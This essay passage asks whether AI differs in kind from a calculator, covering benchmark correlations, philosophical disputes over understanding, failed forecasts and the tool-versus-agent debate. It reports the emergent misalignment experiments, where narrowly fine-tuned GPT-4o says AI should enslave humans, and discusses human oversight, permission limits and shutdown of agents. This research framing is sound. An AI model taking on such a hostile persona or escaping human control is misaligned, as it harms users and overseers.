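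Another critic agreed that something like this could happen but didn't expect it to be sudden. Positive feedback already exists, since AI helps researchers build better AI. It isn't obvious that a new loop inside one system would be much more powerful than the existing loops outside it.

### Is there one ability behind many test scores?

Language models that score well on tests in one subject usually score well in others, much as people do. This suggests that improving a language model, unlike improving a calculator, can bring gains in more than one kind of task. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the pattern in people in 1904 and proposed a single underlying factor, general intelligence, to explain it.

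Researchers measure the pattern by finding the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers. If the tests had nothing in common, no combination would account for much more than any other. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports that the best combination typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation between people. For 19 language models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, he found that it accounted for 90%.

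Larger samples give somewhat lower figures. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten tests. The most recent figure is from *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which used a public leaderboard from July 2026. Among the 96 entries with scores on all twelve tests, the best combination of test scores accounted for 79% of the variation. Some entries were the same model at different settings, so there were fewer than 96 independent cases.

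The pattern also holds for tests that look quite different. Epoch AI, a research group, found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests of the same category and 0.68 between tests of different categories, where 1 would mean that both tests ranked the models identically. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) analyzed twelve tests meant to measure how well AI deals with the physical world. Across 32 models, the main component of these scores had a correlation of 0.95 with general performance on other tests. This could mean that physical understanding depends on general ability. But the tests may also measure physical skill poorly, since leading models that score well on many benchmarks put almost no dishes in the rack when controlling a simulated robot.

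### Do size and training explain the pattern?

A common factor doesn't have to be a common ability, because larger models tend to be better at most things. If two otherwise unrelated skills each correlated at 0.8 with model size, they would correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other, even if improving one never helped the other.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) compared models' scores on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's size could predict, so size explains some of the correlation but not all of it.

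Kearns argues that the single dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. In his simplest analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In his preferred analysis, which includes size, two factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But that analysis also changed the shape of the curve that links ability to score, and when he made only that change, he got almost the same split, 41% and 37%. So the dominant factor seems to have split because of the new curve, not because he included size.

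Release date is another possible explanation, because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, his figure fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu found that release dates could account for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing their effect lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to just under 60%. But Zhu points out that release date also reflects real progress in data and methods.

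These corrections leave a substantial common factor, but they can't rule out every shared cause. Krakauer notes that most developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text and aim at the same well-known tests. Scores on different tests could then rise and fall together because some companies put more work into everything.

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor to look for specialised abilities beneath it. The remaining correlations between his five tests averaged −0.24, which he took as a sign that the general factor had been masking specialised groups. The average is weak evidence, because subtracting a component that draws about equally on five tests forces it towards −0.25, whatever the abilities are like. The two pairs that stayed positively correlated, mathematics with science and school arithmetic with coding, are more informative. Krakauer also reports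 that the general factor's share fell to 64% when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, but he had only four models from that period.

### One number for each model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how far a single number can go. They collected 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and gave each model one number for its capability. Each benchmark got one number for its difficulty and another for how steeply scores rise as capability increases. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

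score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the steepness. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. GPT-4's capability came out at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 3, the formula would give GPT-4 about 23% and GPT-5 about 88%.

The formula matched the real scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. The capability number also tracked a separate measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. It accounted for 85% of the variation in this length (on a logarithmic scale), while single benchmarks accounted for a median of 62%.

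Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully describe a model. Claude models did better than their formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images, while Gemini models did better than predicted with images. A follow-up analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found a second, weaker component. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, a profile that a colleague of the author recognised as "Claude".

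That article describes two worlds that could produce such data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them only because customers want them all and developers pay for each one. The article treats Claude's unusual profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's concentration on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

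A year later, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so its weakness in mathematics wasn't permanent. But this doesn't show whether improvement in one area spreads to others, because Anthropic may have worked on Claude's mathematical ability directly. It would be more informative to train a model in one area and test it in the rest.

These studies are also limited in what they can show about calculators, because they compare language models with each other and include no narrow tools. A sample of narrow tools would not show the same pattern, since a chess engine can beat every person at chess but would score nothing on a history test. The common factor is therefore good evidence that general-purpose systems, unlike narrow tools, improve at many tasks at once. It isn't evidence of a threshold, because the scores are spread along a scale.

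A difference of degree could still be very important. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the dangers of AI, illustrates this with two sisters. It may be meaningless to ask who is smarter if one composes better music and the other writes better novels, but it would be silly to call them equal if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand.

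### When narrow training has broad effects

Experiments that change one part of a model's training avoid some of the problems with correlations. The best-known example is *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none.

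The researchers also changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but training on these examples did not make the model hostile. So the code alone didn't cause the change. The model seems to have learned something more like "act as an assistant who harms people", which affected its answers on other subjects.

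Later work supports this reading. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues got similar effects by training models on bad medical advice, even in a model with only half a billion parameters. That year, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found an internal feature linked to villainous characters that was more active in the affected models. Raising or lowering its activity made the hostile behaviour more or less common. Training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

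This doesn't happen to a calculator. A mistake in its square-root routine will produce wrong square roots, and perhaps errors in functions that use the routine, but the other keys will work as before. In a language model, the same weights contribute to many kinds of behaviour, so a change made for one purpose can affect behaviour that nobody checked.

This is evidence that dispositions spread, which is not quite the same as abilities spreading, because a model can learn to be hostile on many subjects without learning anything about them. Narrow training can also do damage, as Mohsenvand found when extra arithmetic training made his model worse at following instructions. The experiments show that a language model is not a bundle of separate tools, but they don't show that it has a single core of general intelligence. They also weaken part of Ruthenis's account, because the worry that training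 in one area will have unexpected effects in another already applies to small models, well below any plausible threshold.

### Are breadth and depth enough?

Some disputes about "kind" concern what a system is rather than what it can do. In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current AI has general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their case, and many philosophers responded below the post.

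Chen and his co-authors say that general intelligence requires enough breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and enough depth, meaning doing well in each of them. They accept that any exact cut-off would be arbitrary, but think there are clear cases on either side. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it "despite superhuman ability at calculations". A person and a calculator can therefore differ in kind even if there is a continuous range between them, as there is between tall and short people.

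They also object to holding machines to a higher standard than people. They argue that nobody looks inside another person's head to check for understanding, and that most physicists could not match Einstein. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, quotes this comparison and admits he was wrong to doubt that general intelligence had arrived. He still adds "jagged" to the name because the models match experts at some tasks and fail at others.

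This seems a reasonable use of the word "general", and it answers the claim that AI can do only one thing. It is less convincing about learning. Some critics object that language models need far more examples than children do. Chen and his co-authors reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one year. That is true of their chess, but the faster learner would probably pick up an unfamiliar game more easily. Breadth and depth describe what a system can do now, whereas many definitions of general intelligence concern how well it would handle something new.

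The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a different objection in the comments. He wrote that a large enough look-up table could produce every right answer, yet nobody would call it intelligent, so performance can't be the whole of intelligence. He thinks it is fair to judge people and machines differently, because we know other people's brains are like our own. Similarly, a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should be more careful after learning that somebody is making convincing fakes.

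Maudlin is right that performance and intelligence are different ideas, as the example of a lookup table shows. The example is weaker as an argument about actual machines, because a table for long conversations would be impossibly large. A real system that answers new questions well must be doing something else. Maudlin replies that an unintelligent system can be much smaller than such a table, and he cites language models as proof. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen disagree about.

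### Feser's reply on understanding

The philosopher Edward Feser rejects the *Nature* argument more completely. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), he argues that its definition of intelligence is circular, because it defines intelligence as the ability to do "cognitive" tasks, and a cognitive task usually means one that takes intelligence. He also thinks the definition is too broad, because an imitation would satisfy it. Similarly, a miner who defined gold as a yellow metal could "prove" that he had found gold when he had only found pyrite.

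Feser defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into statements and reason logically from one statement to another. In his view, skill in mathematics and science follows from this ability but isn't the same thing. He argues that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, such as the shape of the word "love", and not to their meaning. Form and meaning usually go together, so a program can produce sensible text, and more data will make the imitation better. He compares this to stage magic. However good the trick becomes, we know it isn't real magic because we know what sort of methods magicians use.

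This puts calculators and language models in the same category. Feser doesn't think a chess program has even a narrow kind of intelligence. He and Ruthenis both emphasise forming abstractions and reasoning with them in their descriptions of general intelligence, but Ruthenis thinks a machine could do this, while Feser thinks it could only appear to.

Feser is right that good performance doesn't settle whether a machine understands anything. His definition also includes something that test scores don't measure. The comparison with magic is less persuasive. We know that magicians' methods can't produce magic, but whether physical processes can produce understanding is the question in dispute. Neurons also respond to electrical and chemical signals, not directly to meanings. Feser holds that human thought involves more than this, so his conclusion about machines depends on a wider view of the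 mind that many of his opponents reject.

A reader of Feser's blog asked whether there is anything specific that a computer will never be able to do because it lacks intelligence. If there isn't, the difference in kind that Feser claims sets no limit on the poems or proofs a machine could produce. Feser writes that programs can often be "tripped up" because they miss the nuances of a word. But he adds that more data might fix such mistakes without producing any understanding, so they can't be his main reason for denying that machines understand.

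## Where do comparisons with simple tools mislead?

The reader of Feser's blog who asked for something a computer will never do wanted a prediction, and people have made many of these. Some thought a task needed general intelligence, and then a narrow tool did it. Others thought language models would never do things that newer models did a year or two later. Some researchers promised far too much. Many of these people judged a machine by what the same performance would mean in a person or in an older machine.

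### Hofstadter's prediction about chess

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as a person. If someone invited it to play, it might answer, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." The psychologist Eliot Hearst had persuaded him that programs would never match the best players without a general ability to perceive patterns and recognise abstract concepts.

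In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might rather talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching huge numbers of possible moves on specialised hardware. It could not talk about poetry, or even about chess. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis had already called the prediction disproved after an earlier match, which Kasparov won. He pointed out that Deep Blue couldn't say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

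Davis still thought Hofstadter was right on the deeper point that a reasoner who can abstract has far greater creative and adaptive powers than one who can't. Kasparov won that earlier match by stepping back from the game, working out where the program was weak and exploiting it. Davis expected that a later program might defeat this strategy too, as Deep Blue soon did, but he thought the broader advantage of abstraction would remain. That may well be true, but chess was a poor test of it.

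Hofstadter wrongly assumed that to play chess well, a machine would need whatever people use. The same assumption can make a narrow tool look more impressive than it is. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* reports that some scientists hailed Deep Blue's victory as a landmark on the way to a machine with human-like intelligence. Selmer Bringsjord, who taught logic and AI, replied in 1998 that chess was too easy to show this, and that computers would never be the intellectual equals of people. He was right about chess, but the limits of one chess program are very weak evidence for a claim about all future machines.

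### What language models were never going to do

In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2, an early language model, had failed on. When he described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, the model gave the total as five. Marcus concluded that training a system on huge amounts of text had produced only superficial and unreliable knowledge.

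Scott Alexander later tried the same prompts on a newer version of GPT-3, as he describes in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the newer model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. It scored 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. The half mark was for a story about a lawyer with stained trousers, in which the model sent him to court in a bathing suit but recognised that this was not normal court attire. Alexander also used similar prompts of his own, in case OpenAI had added the right answers to Marcus's examples by hand.

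Another prediction failed even faster. *It takes a body to understand the world*, published in The Conversation in April 2023, argued that GPT-3 could not work out unusual uses for objects, such as fanning a flame with a paper map, because it had no arms or hands. The article said GPT-3 could fake such knowledge only if its training text contained something similar. But it also reported that GPT-4, which had no arms or hands either but had trained on images as well as text, answered the article's three test questions correctly.

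Also in 2023, Jessica Taylor considered a word puzzle that language models found hard. The task is to write 20 words in which exactly two words appear twice in a row and exactly two appear three times in a row. Taylor thought that models might solve this exact puzzle by 2025 but would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she concluded that she had been wrong and had underestimated reasoning models in particular.

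Marcus, in *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, accepts that developers have fixed many individual mistakes but thinks the underlying flaw remains, because language models lack world models, or internal representations of how things unfold over time. Alexander agrees that the fixes don't prove Marcus wrong. His example is ELIZA, a simple early chatbot that would answer "Hello" with "Hello" even in the middle of a long conversation. A programmer could correct this without giving it anything like human intelligence.

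This is a fair defence, but if a wrong answer about trophies is evidence that a model lacks a world model, a right answer should count at least a little against that view. Otherwise no result could count against it. Critics could make their claim easier to test by saying in advance which tasks a system without a world model would always fail.

A 2022 essay by Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning has a similar problem. They wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Developers now also train many models on images and on problems whose answers a computer can check. Defenders of the claim can say that it was never about these models, but then it gives no reason to expect them to fall short of human intelligence.

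### Forecasts that were too high and too low

Early AI researchers were often much too optimistic. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes a 1957 talk in which Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, said that machines could already think, learn and create. He expected them to handle the full range of human problems in the "visible future". In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", but no machine in 1985 came close to this.

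In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that ten years later there was a shortage of radiologists and AI had not replaced any. She thinks that forecasters confuse tasks with jobs. Classifying an image is a task, while most jobs also require people to see how different tasks fit together and adapt to unexpected events. The shortage shows that Hinton was wrong to advise against training radiologists, but it doesn't settle whether AI reads scans better than they do.

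Recent forecasts of what AI can do have been too low more often than too high. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, and the general public did worst. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

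Forecasts in a different survey were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. The table shows some forecasts from both sources.

| Forecaster | Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
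| Todd | FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers (median) | AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem | about 2054 | 2026 |
| Epoch AI's survey (median) | FrontierMath | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Epoch AI's survey (median) | OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks | 60% by the end of 2025 | 72.6% |

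The researchers gave their date of 2054 in December 2024. Todd notes that less than two years later, in September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems. The proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

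Todd gives two main reasons for his mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread low scores by counting the points gained. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the score, so he now thinks an equal step from 10% would reach 20%, rather than 12%. Scores can't keep doubling, since none can exceed 100%, but this pattern explains why a test can look almost impossible for years and then be solved quickly.

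Forecasters were better at predicting AI's effects on the economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large change in employment or economic output by late 2026, and there was none. They underestimated what AI could do on tests, which is what matters for the calculator argument, but it seems wrong to conclude that people underestimate everything about AI. Few of these forecasters said they were thinking of calculators, so their errors don't directly count against that comparison. But anyone who lists the failures of current models as permanent limits needs a reason to think newer models will share them.

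### Good at hard tasks and bad at easy ones

People who expect too much of AI are often comparing it with humans. A person who can prove theorems can also count, so we naturally expect the same of a machine. Mitchell describes the abilities of current AI as "jagged" because a system can do very well on one problem and fail on another that seems similar.

One of her examples concerns a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis in total. Researchers at Apple added the remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, but a model that treats every number as part of the sum might subtract the five and get 185. All the models they tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this.

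That finding is from 2025, and newer models may well ignore the small kiwis. But strong models still had surprising weaknesses in 2026. In the simulated robot test, GPT-6.2 Astra could add on an abacus, but it and its rivals got hardly any dishes into the dishwasher. Loading a dishwasher is simple only by human standards, because it depends on grasping and balance, which people practise from infancy. It is perhaps stranger that the strongest models occasionally made mistakes in very long sums, because they could clearly do every step and had room to write it all down.

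Mitchell also warns that high scores can mislead. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones, which suggests it had seen the earlier problems. Another network seemed good at recognising skin cancer but was partly relying on rulers, which doctors had often placed beside malignant growths in the training photographs and not beside harmless ones.

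This unevenness is compatible with the evidence that language models which do well on one test tend to do well on others, because that evidence compares models with each other. It suggests that the best model at mathematics will probably be among the best at coding, but not that a model which solves hard problems will solve all the easier ones. Similarly, the best swimmer in a class of beginners may be unable to dive.

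### Two rules for judging an unfamiliar intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think people are wrong to rank all minds on one scale, with narrow AI below humans and superintelligence above them. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no obviously correct way to weigh them against each other.

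Suppose system A scores 90 on proofs and 10 on housework, while system B scores 50 and 60. If both skills count equally, B has the higher average, 55 to 50. If proofs count twice as much as housework, A has the higher average, about 63 to 53, even though neither system has changed.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar", because it is like our own, and AI "strange". They expect a strange intelligence to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. Their advice comes down to two rules:

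- A bizarre failure on one task, or a small range of tasks, does not show that a system lacks general intelligence.
- Success on one task, such as an IQ test, does not show that a system has a broad range of human-like abilities.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case for the first rule relies partly on images that fool computers. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier gives it the wrong label. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were responding consistently to patterns in the images that people can't see. Critics had taken the errors as proof that the classifier had learned nothing real about the objects, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that it was using an unfamiliar method, which fails in different cases from ours. People also make ridiculous mistakes when looking at optical illusions, and nobody takes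 this as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

This seems right as a rule about intelligence, but it doesn't excuse unreliability. A hospital that wants software to read prescriptions should reject a program that makes one absurd mistake in every hundred, even if it is brilliant at everything else. The rule also covers only isolated failures. Failure at most unfamiliar tasks would be good evidence against a system's generality.

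The second rule would have helped the scientists who were so impressed by Deep Blue. It can be too strict for language models if it means that one test provides no evidence about another. Epoch AI's median correlation between tests of different kinds was 0.68, so a typical test would account for about 0.68² = 46% of the variation between models on another. A correlation of that size is useful for choosing between two models, but it doesn't show that either can do what a person with the same score could do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mainly want to prevent that inference from model to person.

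### A calculator waits for someone to use it

A pocket calculator does nothing until somebody presses a key, and it stops once it has shown the answer. People who compare AI to a calculator often assume, without arguing for it, that AI is passive too. This assumption matters more for safety than for poetry, because a machine that only gives answers does most of its harm through people who act on those answers.

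A language model on its own is passive. It is a large file of numbers that produces nothing until some software gives it text. But a short program can turn it into an agent. The program gives the model a goal and prompts it for the next step. It then carries out that step, for example by running some code or moving a robot's arm, adds the result to the text and prompts the model again. The model may respond a hundred times after a person types a single sentence.

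An engineer could also connect a calculator to a loop like this, but the calculator would still only do sums, because it can't take a goal and suggest a step towards it. A general-purpose model can, so its passivity depends on how people use it and is much easier to remove than a calculator's.

### The debate over tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that people could avoid some of the dangers of advanced AI by building tools instead of agents. The proposal was part of his criticism, posted on the forum LessWrong, of the institute where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked. His main example was Google Maps, which compares possible routes and displays the best one. The user can then follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

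In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent may do the same calculation to work out which action would best achieve some aim. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool describes it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. He thought this would leave people in control even if the tool planned far better than they did.

Yudkowsky replied a few weeks later that describing a plan is harder than it sounds. A driver can judge a route at a glance because it is short and the aim is simple. A plan to cure a disease might have millions of consequences, too many to display. The system would have to choose which ones to show, and to choose well it would need to know what people care about, which is much of the problem Karnofsky hoped to avoid. Yudkowsky agreed that asking a person to approve a plan is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't help much if the person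 can't understand the plan.

The writer Gwern Branwen made a different objection in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that even if tools are safer, people will have strong reasons to turn them into agents. One is speed, since a trading program that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose to one that doesn't. Another is that acting makes a system better at thinking. An agent can decide which data to collect, which experiment to try and when to stop calculating, while a tool must work with whatever its user supplies.

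Later events mostly fit Branwen's argument. Gemini became far better at long sums when it could write and run a program, which is a small action of the kind he had in mind, and companies now sell AI agents widely. But how strongly his argument applies depends on the task. Nobody has turned the pocket calculator into an agent, because a sum takes one step and the user knows exactly what to ask. The pressure to turn tools into agents should be strongest for long tasks with many small decisions, which take the most work to supervise.

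Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a different idea of a tool in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the buildings and the work. They expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, and think people can and should stay in control of it. They propose methods such as monitoring systems, limiting their permissions and building in ways to shut them down, much as engineers already do with other powerful machines. These methods don't rely on AI being passive.

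The word "tool" therefore has two meanings in this debate. Karnofsky's tool doesn't act, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's may act as long as people can control it. An aeroplane's autopilot is a tool only in the second sense. Yudkowsky would probably reply that operators can't keep this kind of control over a system much more intelligent than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence alone makes a system that powerful, since it also needs access to money, equipment and people's cooperation. Calling AI a tool doesn't settle this factual disagreement.

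Aguirre also wants people to build tools, but he doesn't expect companies to stop there unless the law makes them. He thinks the danger comes from combining great autonomy, great generality and superhuman intelligence. A system could be very strong in one or two of these and still be a tool. A chess engine, for example, is superhuman but narrow. Aguirre proposes limits on the computing power that developers may use, and strict liability for harm from systems that combine all three properties, so developers would have to pay even if they hadn't been careless. Developers of more limited systems would get some legal protection.

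This proposal partly avoids Branwen's objection, because it would change the incentives he described. But it would be hard to write into law. All three properties come in degrees, and the European Commission has already struggled to define generality alone. A company could also sell a model that counts as a tool, and a customer could turn it into an agent with a short program.

### Do metaphors change how people judge AI?

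Mitchell thinks metaphors affect how people use AI and how governments regulate it. If officials see AI as a new kind of tool, they may treat it like a medical device or a car. If they see it as an agent that could turn against people, they are more likely to consider limits on computing power. She also cites Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, who defended the legality of training AI on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person learning from textbooks. Mitchell replies that nobody who thought of the AI as a library could argue this way.

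Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, objects to calling AI a collaborator and thinks "tool" is more accurate and fairer. His concern is who gets credit. With ordinary software, programmers get credit for the program and users for what they make with it. AI also depends on large numbers of badly paid people who label the training data, and he argues that praising AI as a partner hides their work. But the word "tool" would help these workers only if people counted them among the toolmakers, and few people think about who made the tools they use.

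Mitchell and Sarkar argue for these effects but don't measure them, whereas some other researchers have run experiments. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues (2020) had 260 people read a description of what was presented as an AI assistant and then talk to it. Some descriptions compared the assistant to somebody highly competent, such as a trained professional, and others to somebody much less able, such as a toddler. A hidden person wrote the assistant's replies without knowing which description the participant had read.

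The assistant was equally good in every case, but people rated it more highly after using it if the description had led them to expect less. A further study found that people were more interested in trying an assistant that sounded competent. A modest comparison may therefore put people off at first and then leave them pleasantly surprised. If this applies to comparisons with calculators, somebody who expects "only a calculator" might be more impressed by a chatbot than somebody who expects an expert. However, the experiment didn't test that comparison, and it took place before ChatGPT, when most people had little experience of capable assistants.

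Ziv Epstein and colleagues tested the effect of calling AI a tool in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), which followed the sale of an AI-generated portrait at Christie's for $432,500. They described an AI system to some people as a tool and to others as an agent. The wording changed how human-like the system seemed, and with it how people divided credit and responsibility among the system and the humans involved. This supports Sarkar's worry that language can move credit from people to machines. It doesn't show which division is correct, and judgements about a painting may not carry over to judgements about what AI will be able to do.

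### How to test an analogy

Anyone can check an analogy by naming the property the two things share and asking whether the conclusion depends on it. It often helps to look for a third thing that has the same property but for which the conclusion is false.

The fact that a calculator never acts on its own doesn't show that AI never will. The comparison might rest on both being electronic machines that follow a program. But a burglar alarm can also be such a machine, and it calls the police while its owner is asleep, so having that property doesn't prevent a machine from acting on its own.

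A defender of the comparison could make a better case by pointing out that a language model, like a calculator, does nothing until it receives an input. Whether this supports the conclusion depends on who supplies the input. The comparison works fairly well when a person types every question and reads every answer, but it no longer supports the conclusion for an agent, which gets nearly all its inputs from software.

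Comparisons with people can fail the same test. Mathematicians can load a dishwasher because they have hands and years of practice at picking things up, not because they can prove theorems. If an AI shares only their skill at proofs, that is no reason to expect it to load a dishwasher too.

Some comparisons with calculators are sound. A pupil who always uses a calculator gets less practice at mental arithmetic, and a pupil who always has a chatbot write their essays gets less practice at writing. Both pupils lose practice because the machine does work they would otherwise have done, regardless of how general the machine is or whether it understands the essay.
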